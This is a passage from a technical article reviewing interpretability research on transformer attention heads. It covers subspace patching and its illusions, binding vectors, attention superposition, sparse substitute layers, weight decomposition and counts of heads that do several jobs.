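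A subspace found by DAS can score perfectly without representing the variable it was matched to. A second experiment used BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, such as "taxi" implying "car", again with 100% accuracy. But the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts that each identified one of the words, so the model had stored the words rather than the relation. DAS could also partly control the output of an untrained network when the network's hidden layer was far larger than its input.

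*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables. A high score is therefore evidence for the proposed algorithm only over the alternatives that someone has also tested.

### Vectors that link a name to its attribute

When a prompt mentions several people, the model must track which facts belong to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. They propose that the model marks "Alice" and "France" with one label and "Bob" and "Thailand" with another, and answers by finding the country with the same label as the name in the question.

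More precisely, they propose that each label is a pair of vectors that the model adds to its representations of the words. For the k-th pair,

activation at the name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at the country = g(country) + c(k)

where b(k) and c(k) are the binding vectors. This predicts that exchanging c(1) and c(2), while leaving the countries in place, will link Alice to Thailand and Bob to France.

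To test this, they estimated the difference between the two binding vectors by subtracting the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaging over 500 samples. The countries varied across samples so their effects would average out. They then added the difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", and did the same for the names. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30b, scored against the original text. The score compares only the two places in the prompt, so a value near 0 means the model nearly always gave the other person's city.

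| Binding vectors exchanged | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Between the countries and between the names | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors of the same length, names | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the best evidence for matching labels, because the two exchanges cancelled out when both were made. If they had merely disrupted the model, making both should have done more damage than making one.

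The vectors also worked across tasks. With three people in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding information and replaced it with vectors from a different task. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own vectors, 0.80 with vectors from a task about fruits, 0.71 with vectors from one about coloured shapes, 0.47 with vectors from one with short biographies, and 0.31 with random vectors. Since chance is 0.33, most of these are clear cases of cross-prompt transfer with a matched control.

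The effect appeared in all sufficiently large models of the Pythia and LLaMA families and was stronger in larger models. There was at least one exception, a question-answering task in which the model linked names and attributes differently.

None of these experiments identifies a head. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some heads compare binding vectors, but their results don't depend on which ones. Because they changed the activations at a word in every layer at once, the experiment shows what the stored activations contain, but not how the model builds them or uses them to find the answer.

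### Three ways to find a name in a long list

Two or three people make an easy test. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that a single kind of label no longer explains the answers. They describe three signals that a model could use:

- A *positional* signal gives the place of the right group in the list, such as "second".
- A *lexical* signal gives the word in the question, and the model looks for the group that contains it.
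- A *reflexive* signal points directly to the answer word, wherever it appears in the text.

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, the team patched the residual vector at the last token of a source prompt into a target prompt. The target prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves, so its answer is "pie". After the patch, a positional signal for the second group leads to "jam" in the target list, a lexical signal for Ann leads to "ale", and a reflexive signal leads to "pie".

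In gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of a 20-group list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the signal gave only an approximate position.

The other two signals make up for this, depending on where the answer is in its group. If it comes last, as "tea" does in "Tim loves tea", the model relies mainly on the lexical signal. If it comes first, as "Tim" does when the question is "Who loves tea?", the model uses the reflexive signal. The lexical signal can't work in that case because attention doesn't reach later words, so the vector at "Tim" contains nothing about "tea".

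To distinguish a reflexive signal from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the second prompt an answer, "cod", that doesn't occur in the original prompt. Patching the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but patching the next layer did. So the earlier vector holds a pointer, which doesn't work if the word it points to is missing from the original prompt.

They combined the three signals in a formula for the score of the i-th group:

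score(i) = positional bell curve at i + lexical bonus if i is the lexical target + reflexive bonus if i is the reflexive target

The bell curve is wider for groups in the middle of the list. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions for gemma-2-2b-it scored 0.95 on average. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 scored by treating all groups as equally likely.

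The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The tests covered two tasks for all nine models and ten tasks for two of them. Adding 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups shifted the balance by weakening the lexical signal and nearly eliminating the positional signal for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

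These results go beyond what the IOI circuit could have shown, because an IOI prompt introduces only two names, and a signal for "first" or "second", like that of the S-inhibition heads, is enough to tell them apart. However, the patches replaced the whole vector at the last token, so they separate the three signals by their effects on the answer but do not locate each in its own subspace.

### Patches that use a dormant pathway

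The main objection is that patching a subspace can change the output exactly as predicted even if the model never uses that subspace to carry the variable, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. A two-dimensional example is enough to show how this can happen.

Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first coordinate differs between the prompts, but no later component responds to it, so it is *disconnected*. Later components respond to the second coordinate, but it is 0 on both prompts, so it is *dormant*. In normal operation, this component therefore contributes nothing to the difference between the model's outputs on A and B.

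Now patch from A into B along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The activations have projections of 1/√2 and −1/√2 on v, a difference of √2, so the formula from DAS gives

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and later components respond to it.

| Patch from A into B | New activation | Value that later components read |
|---|---|---|
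| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates (the whole activation) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

The difference between the prompts comes from the disconnected coordinate, and the effect on the output comes from the dormant one. Gradient descent will find such a diagonal if it improves the score. The table also suggests two ways to check whether a direction is genuine. The direction should still work after the experimenter removes its disconnected part, and patching the whole component should have a similar effect.

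Makelov and colleagues ran both checks on IOI in GPT-2 small. The variable they studied was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. At the last token, they used DAS to find one direction for this variable in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to be unimportant, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference. At 100% the difference fell to zero, and above 100% the model favoured the wrong name. The figure in brackets is the share of prompts on which the model switched to the wrong name.

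| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The MLP direction fails both checks that the residual direction passes. MLPs are especially prone to this problem. In GPT-2 small, an MLP computes 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. The team found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

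The residual stream is safer to patch than an MLP because everything that earlier components contribute at a position has to pass through it. Heads can bypass an MLP by writing directly to the stream, which can leave the MLP dormant.

But the check on the residual stream relied on knowing the heads. The later heads together read every direction of the stream, so none is strictly disconnected. Makelov and colleagues instead counted a direction as disconnected if the three name movers' queries do not depend on it. They also confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction. So the best-validated residual-stream variable for this task depends partly on the head-level circuit.

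### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, so even a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part, and removing that part can weaken a correct patch.

They demonstrate this on a toy network from the original paper. Its hidden vector for input x is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. The third entry carries the signal, so patching it from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. When Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of that direction, the output only reaches 1.8, so the test seems to reject the direction that carries the signal.

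This calculation depends on the length of the direction. Removing the disconnected part leaves a vector shorter than 1, and the calculation uses it at that length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the hidden vector becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Both the genuine direction and the misleading one then pass the test, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both reduce to it. The example therefore can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from misleading ones.

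Their criticism of the evidence from language models is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, and they read this as a failure to find anything. A 50% fall in the logit difference can also reflect a tiny change in probability. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components that each account for half the logit difference would together reverse the answer.

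Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect for factual recall, for instance when a patch makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model give the other answer.

The two teams agree on the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues also found a direction for name position after layer 8. Its accuracy was about 70%, compared with only 4% in the MLP. The objection is therefore a serious problem for subspaces inside MLPs but much less of one for the residual stream.

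Wu and colleagues then looked for the same variable in individual heads. Accuracy was about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the combined output of that layer's heads, and 0% in each head alone. Accuracy fell most when they left out head 8.6 or 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, but those two together reached less than 20%. They conclude that the information is spread across heads and complete only in combination.

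A head can contribute to the answer and still score 0%, because this measure counts only patches that change the answer. A head that supplies a quarter of the signal, for example, would score 0%. Wang and colleagues reversed the model's average preference by replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads, two of which are in layer 7. Both results would be expected if a few heads each add part of the variable and the name movers respond to the total.

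## The case that the real units are smaller than heads and spread across them

A model's designers fix the number and width of the heads in each layer before training. Nothing in training directly favors keeping each function inside one head, because later components receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. On this third view, heads are divisions of the architecture, and a learned function may take up only part of a head, or parts of several. This would explain why Wu and colleagues found the signal for name position in the combined output of a layer's heads but not in any single head.

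The main hypothesis of this kind, attention superposition, is that the model spreads one attention function over several heads, each of which also takes part in other functions. The term comes from research on neurons, where "superposition" means that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. A layer with 12 heads might likewise hold many more than 12 rules for moving information.

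### A toy model and its authors' doubts

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed the hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain "skip-trigrams" were more common than chance. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, predict C". The rules they chose shared the same A, for example

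0 … 1 → 4

0 … 2 → 5

A single head cannot follow both rules by attending back to the 0, because it would read the same vector in both cases and raise the same logits. When the data contained more such rules than the model had heads, the model spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers warned that studying one head in isolation could therefore be misleading.

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explained how two heads can solve the task. Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as if 0 had occurred earlier. Head 1 attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels what head 0 wrote. With invented numbers, the logit of "4" after a 1 is:

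| Earlier text | Head 0 adds | Head 1 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Does not contain 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The cancellation resembles the one in Adhikari's two-head IOI model. Two heads can handle many of these rules without error, so the task did not create the shortage of heads that was supposed to force superposition. Trained models divide the work less neatly, with each head taking some of the rules. Even so, the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up by others, had a similar problem. After a commenter outlined a simpler solution to its task, one of its authors wrote that they were much less impressed by the work in retrospect, although the trained model had learned the more complicated solution.

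Jermyn, Olah and Conerly described a different toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They generated five artificial heads with sparse attention patterns and sparse OV matrices, then trained a model to reproduce their joint output with only two heads, each a mixture of the five. The mixtures formed a regular geometric arrangement like those known from superposition in neurons. They tended not to see this with dense OV matrices. The experiment shows that superposition can be a good solution when heads are scarce. However, they gave the model the five attention patterns and let it add them together, whereas a real head has to compute its own pattern with a softmax.

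### Rebuilding an attention layer from smaller units

Researchers look for superposition in language models by training a substitute for an attention layer. The substitute has far more units than the layer has heads, but uses only a few at a time. If these units are easier to understand than heads, they may be closer to the functions the model learned.

In 2025 Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, reported preliminary work with one such substitute, the multitoken transcoder. They trained versions with 100,000 units, or "features", on an 18-layer transformer. Each feature detects some property at a source position, moves the resulting number to later positions, and writes it there along a fixed direction. To move the number, it uses a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns:

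output of feature f at position i = Σⱼ ( Σₕ w_fh · aʰᵢⱼ ) · f(xⱼ) · d_f

Here aʰᵢⱼ is the attention of head h from position i to position j, f(xⱼ) is how strongly the feature detects its property at j, and d_f is the direction it writes. The weights w_fh, which the team calls head loadings, show which heads carry the feature. Induction features, for example, relied mainly on heads already known as induction heads.

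For comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The team took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. But a feature that can mix heads has more freedom, so it should fit somewhat better even without superposition. It would also fit better if several heads did the same job side by side, as the three name movers do in GPT-2 small.

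They also found signs of functions spread over layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, jointly on the value vectors (what heads read from the positions they attend to) of layers 4 and 10. It needed about half as many active directions as two separate autoencoders with the same error. The team chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so part of the reduction may come from both layers handling the same information.

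He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, that also computes its own attention patterns. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 in each layer, with 64 active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active. Each small head reads one number from a source position and writes along one direction. The QK circuits had to stay as wide as those of ordinary heads, because narrower ones made the substitute much less accurate. To save parameters, groups of 64 or 128 small heads share one QK circuit.

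About 25% of the units that He and colleagues learned are spread over several of the original heads. One of these units predicts "you" by induction, for example when "thank" recurs after an earlier "thank you". It corresponds almost equally to heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. Both are induction heads, so this unit shows two heads sharing a familiar job, and labelling each an induction head would not have been misleading.

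Other units have much narrower roles than those researchers have usually assigned to heads. When Llama-3.1-8B completes "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three units do the same for 62.

He and colleagues also had a language model write explanations of Lorsa's Pythia-160M units and scored how well these predicted the units' activity. The scores were about the same as for sparse autoencoder features. Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15. So its units are about as easy to describe as those of an established method, but a substitute layer with understandable units can still compute its output differently from the original layer.

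### Why copying does not fit into one direction

Both substitutes let each unit write along only one direction. In matrix terms, the unit's OV circuit has rank one, meaning that it has the form u vᵀ. Given a vector x at the source position, it writes

u vᵀ x = (v · x) u

The size of the output depends on x, but its direction is always u. This is enough for a rule like "after A and B, predict C", but not for copying. Let m and j be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "Mary" and "John". A head that copies names has to turn m into m and j into j, and no rank-one matrix can do both, because its outputs all lie along u. The matrix m mᵀ + j jᵀ copies both names, but it is the sum of two rank-one units. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies many names, so representing it would take many such units.

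As a result, these methods split up what may be single functions. For example, Lorsa has separate units in Pythia-160M for induction on "ve", on last names and on Italian text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) argue that copying might be easier to understand as one behaviour. They suspect that some real heads cannot be approximated well by any sum of heads whose QK and OV circuits both have rank one.

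Jermyn and colleagues investigated how many directions attention functions typically need. They grouped features with similar head loadings, since features that share an attention pattern but write different things could be parts of one wider function. They expected many small groups for simple rules and a few large ones for copying. Instead, group sizes varied smoothly and did not form separate populations, so they found no evidence of a natural number of directions for a unit.

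The 25% figure is a share of Lorsa units. If the method breaks a copying function into fifty units, that function counts fifty times, so the share of a layer's functions that extend over several heads could be higher or lower than 25%.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

A multitoken transcoder takes the original attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, approached this by keeping the original heads and breaking down their inputs. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual-stream vectors at the two positions as sums of features. If position i contains features pₛ with strengths αₛ, and position j contains features rₜ with strengths βₜ, then the attention score before the softmax becomes

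xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ = Σₛ Σₜ αₛ βₜ ( pₛᵀ W_QK rₜ )

plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders miss. Each term shows how much one feature at the current position and one at the source position contribute to the score.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carried the name attended to "Sally" both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts.

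When a text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended with "Aunt Mary", two feature matches contributed independently to the heads' attention from the final "Mary" to "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the final position matched a "comes after Mary" feature at "Sue", and an aunt-or-uncle feature at the final position matched the same feature at "Sue". Pairs that mixed features from the two matches contributed little, so these heads were applying at least two separate matching rules at once.

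Kamath and colleagues also measured how much each head contributes to a link between two features. They multiplied the strengths of the two features, the head's attention between their positions, and how strongly its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. Several heads can contribute to the same link. In the Aunt Sally experiment, the team had to intervene on 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect self-repair, in which other heads start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop. Freezing the attention of all other heads cut the number of interventions needed by more than half. A count of the heads that share a function can therefore include some that play little part when nobody intervenes.

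Attention weights depend on competition between positions, so a high score for "Sally" does not lead to much attention if another token scores higher. With this method, researchers still have to look for such competitors by hand. The method describes the features that heads respond to but does not regroup the heads' weights into new units.

### Splitting up the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), mainly from the interpretability company Goodfire, regroups the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. The method divides the model's own weight matrices into simple parts that add up to the originals, rather than training a substitute with a different architecture.

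1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder: W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ. A subcomponent reads its input along v and writes along u.
2. Train a second network to predict how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a factor between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may be removed completely, partly or not at all. Choose some factors at random and others by searching for the combination that damages the model's output most.
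4. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance predictions so that the output stays close to the original, while as few subcomponents as possible count as important.

The search for damaging combinations guards against a weakness of ordinary ablation. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so they look unimportant, even though removing only one would change it. This method must treat both as important.

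The final decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 matter at an average token. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many available, the number in use barely changed, whereas in the transcoders they used for comparison it grew roughly in proportion to the number available. This suggests that the method does not keep dividing functions into narrower pieces.

The decomposition is only approximate. With only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal changed the output drastically, so the importance values are provisional.

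A layer's query matrix is stored as a stack of its heads' query matrices, so a subcomponent can extend over several heads. Here, the vector u of a query subcomponent has 768 entries, in blocks of 128 for each of the six heads. If five of those blocks were zero, the subcomponent would lie entirely in one head. No query or key subcomponent lies entirely in one head in the second layer, which the team studied most closely.

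Bushnaq and colleagues call nonzero weights in several heads weak evidence that a computation is distributed. The training objective doesn't reward keeping a subcomponent inside one head, and learned numbers are rarely exactly zero. A subcomponent can also be present in every head but matter in only one or two. For example, one that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" has most of its weight in two heads and a negligible amount in the other four. The team therefore had to look at what the subcomponents do to find out whether heads share a function.

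### One rule for attending to the previous token

Head 1 in the second layer is a typical previous token head, with about 60% of its attention on the token just before the current one. Other heads in the layer also attend to that token, but less. They could do so independently or through a shared learned mechanism.

Putting the subcomponents into the formula for an attention score gives a sum over pairs, each made up of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent k. In head h, one pair contributes

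( v_c · xᵢ ) × ( u_cʰ · R u_kʰ ) × ( v_k · xⱼ )

where u_cʰ and u_kʰ are the blocks belonging to head h, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The two outer factors depend on the text and are the same for every head. The middle factor differs by head and distance but does not depend on the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outer factors are 2 and 3, and that at distance 1 the middle factor is 0.5 in one head and 0.3 in another. The pair then adds 3 to the score for the previous token in one head and 1.8 in the other. If the middle factor falls to zero at distance 20 in both heads, the pair has no effect on attention to a token that far back.

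The layer's largest query subcomponent, number 316, and its largest key subcomponent, number 329, behave this way. They matter at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. In head 1 and several other heads, their middle factor is highest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the pair by ablation. Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Subtracting only the pair's contribution had a similar effect on individual prompts. So the heads' attention to recent tokens depends on shared subcomponents, and these results are much better evidence of that than the nonzero weights. But the ablation removed the subcomponent from all heads at once, so it does not show how much each head's share matters for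 the model's predictions.

The heads use this shared rule to carry different information. Their OV circuits read from parts of the residual stream that overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. The team tentatively suggests that several heads together can read more about the previous token than one head could. The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks to direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at different ranges in different heads.

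In one example from the last layer, a generic rule moves specific content. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Query and key subcomponents that are active almost everywhere direct attention from "lost" to "princess", while a value subcomponent and an output subcomponent carry the information that the person is female. Without that output subcomponent, the model's top prediction is "his".

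Keeping only six subcomponents, including these two, raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when the team searched for damaging combinations of the others. With 150 subcomponents kept, the probability was 0.443 under the same kind of search. As with the IOI circuit, the apparent size of the mechanism depends on the ablation used to define it.

### Whether anyone has a confirmed example

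In May 2026, a month after the Goodfire paper, Luger and colleagues suspected that some attention functions extend over several heads, but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Three of them, Jermyn, Luger and Batson, had also worked on *Progress on Attention*, which reported growing confidence in attention superposition. The two statements are compatible. The earlier work found that features which combine heads fit a layer's output better overall, whereas Luger and colleagues want to confirm the idea with a particular behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. They would also be interested in a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active.

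They exclude a group of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that together determine where to break a line, because each head is interpretable alone. That standard would also exclude the "you" unit in Pythia-160M, since both of its heads are recognisable induction heads. It would exclude the previous-token rule too, at least as far as head 1 is concerned, because that head's function is visible from its own attention pattern.

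He and colleagues accept more kinds of evidence, including heads with several unrelated jobs, which they count in favour of superposition by analogy with neurons. Luger and colleagues reject this inference because a head, unlike a neuron, can write along many directions. A neuron writes along only one, so later components need the outputs of other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies, but a head's output alone can be enough to distinguish its jobs. A head with several jobs is therefore compatible with superposition but does not establish it.

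Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that heads share computations. They reserve the term "attention head superposition" for a group of heads that carries out more computations than it has heads. They analysed three attention behaviours in a layer of six heads, and three is too few to show superposition in that sense.

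## Whether a head does only one job

One head could have several functions even if each function were confined to a single head. Wang and colleagues showed that the name movers of GPT-2 small copy names reliably, but they did not test what these heads do with other words. Researchers have since looked for other functions in the heads' weights and in their behaviour on ordinary text.

### What a name mover's weights can do

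Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, infer what heads do without running the model on any text. They multiply a head's OV matrix by the embedding matrix E on one side and the unembedding matrix U on the other:

M = E · W_OV · U

The result is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row s and column t estimates how much the head raises the logit of t when it attends to s. For most models, Elhelo and Geva first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP.

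A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries, so they check selected pairs of tokens. They collected pairs for 20 relations, such as a country and its capital, a word and its first letter, or a name and itself. A head's score for a relation is

φ = share of pairs (s, t) in which t is among the k highest entries of row s

For GPT-2, k is 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations. A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. A name-copying head, for example, must rank the right name first for at least 20 of the 132 names on the GPT-2 list. The same procedure with the signs in M reversed finds heads that suppress a token.

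The threshold is low, but random matrices rarely reach it. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads implemented at least one relation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices. In the other five models that Elhelo and Geva studied, no random matrix reached the threshold.

The method identified all the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small as heads that copy or suppress names. It also found 25 previously unreported heads in the model that perform similar operations. Every head that earlier studies had labelled also implemented other relations.

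This is evidence that name movers can do more than move names, but M describes only the OV circuit, so it shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, not whether it ever does. Elhelo and Geva compared the scores with the heads' actual outputs on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". The correlation for name copying was 0.95 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.57 in Pythia-12B, but for giving a word's last letter it was only 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablation gave more direct evidence that models use these heads. In Pythia-12B, removing the heads with the highest name-copying scores lowered accuracy on a name-copying task from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads had no effect.

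A head can also implement several relations by doing one job, so the number of relations can overstate the number of jobs. Suppose a head attending to "France" raises the logits of "France", "French" and "Paris". It would score on copying, languages and capitals, although one could describe its job as writing words associated with the attended token.

Elhelo and Geva also sorted the relations into four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation) and counted the heads with relations from more than one category. These made up 38% of the classified heads in GPT-2 XL, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in two Pythia models and 11% in two Llama-3.1 models. Heads in larger models may be more specialised, but they may also do more jobs that the 20 relations don't cover. Counting categories doesn't solve the problem with "France" either, because copying is in the algorithmic category and naming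 capitals is in the knowledge category.

### Directions inside head 9.6

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for separate functions inside the name mover 9.6 by splitting its weight matrices. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular, as are v₁, v₂, …, and each σ gives the size of its term. A QK matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 terms. Ahmad and colleagues multiplied every term in every head and MLP by a factor between 0 and 1, and trained these factors to keep the model's predictions on IOI close to the original while using as few terms as possible. With about 9% of the terms, accuracy was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model.

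Three of the important directions in head 9.6 respond to recognisable properties of a token:

- The 7th separates names from actions. Names have an average value of 3.52, while words such as "went" and "gave" have an average of −4.44.
- The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. In one prompt "Kevin" had a value of 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.
- The 1st responds to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, with a value 20 to 25 times larger than for later tokens.

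Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head carries out several independent computations. But the directions could be parts of a single job, since a head that moves names has to distinguish them from verbs. The first-token direction also appears in head 10.0, another name mover.

Singular value decomposition produces perpendicular directions for any matrix, even one that has only one function, so finding separate directions is not evidence of separate functions. It would be better evidence if changing one direction altered one function and left the others intact. In a broadly similar intervention on another task, choosing between "he" and "she", Ahmad and colleagues reliably flipped the model's prediction by changing a direction's strength. They acknowledge that their method does not yet establish the causal role of each direction.

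### Counting jobs in GPT-2 small

The most complete count of heads with several jobs comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, who inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they joined the outputs of its 12 heads into one long vector (before the final matrix that writes to the residual stream) and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. Each feature's direction then consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the share of feature i that belongs to head k is

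share = length of slice k / sum of the lengths of all 12 slices

For each head, an annotator looked at the ten features with the largest shares and judged whether they were related.

| Judgement of the top ten features | Heads | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| All related (one job plausible) | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

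The paper gives two figures for polysemantic heads because it uses two cutoffs. Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten related features. The other 130, just over 90%, seem to have at least two jobs. The 81.9% figure counts only the 118 heads in the last row. The share with several clear jobs lies between these figures. It should include heads with two groups of features, but not heads with a single stray feature, which is weak evidence of a second job. Counting the last two rows gives 122 heads, or about 85%.

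The autoencoder features for 10.2, one of the polysemantic heads, suggested that it both copies a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. Kissane and colleagues tested this without the autoencoder by writing prompts for both tasks and ablating each head in layer 10 in turn. On both tasks, ablating 10.2 harmed the model's predictions more than ablating any other head in the layer.

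The method is better at showing that a head does several jobs than at showing that it does only one. Ten features are a small sample, and they can all reflect a head's main job even if it has others. The autoencoders also miss some of what heads do. They reconstructed activations on IOI prompts poorly in the last layers, and Kissane and colleagues suspect that features for the negative name movers were missing.

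The count also depends on how broadly the annotator describes a job. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of the text and raise the logits of related words. The annotator classed the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say it could plausibly be a general "context" head.

In this survey, Kissane and colleagues flag three heads in the IOI circuit, 9.9, 4.11 and 6.9, as possible single-job heads. Their labels largely agree with those of Wang and colleagues. Kissane and colleagues describe 9.9 as copying, usually of names, with some induction. For 4.11, all ten features fit a previous token head, and they label 6.9 an induction head.

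The S-inhibition head 7.9 helps steer attention away from the repeated name on IOI prompts, but its top features in ordinary text concern phrases used in reasoning and justification, such as "just because" and "in fact". Inhibition may be a minor part of what this head does.

### One job under several names

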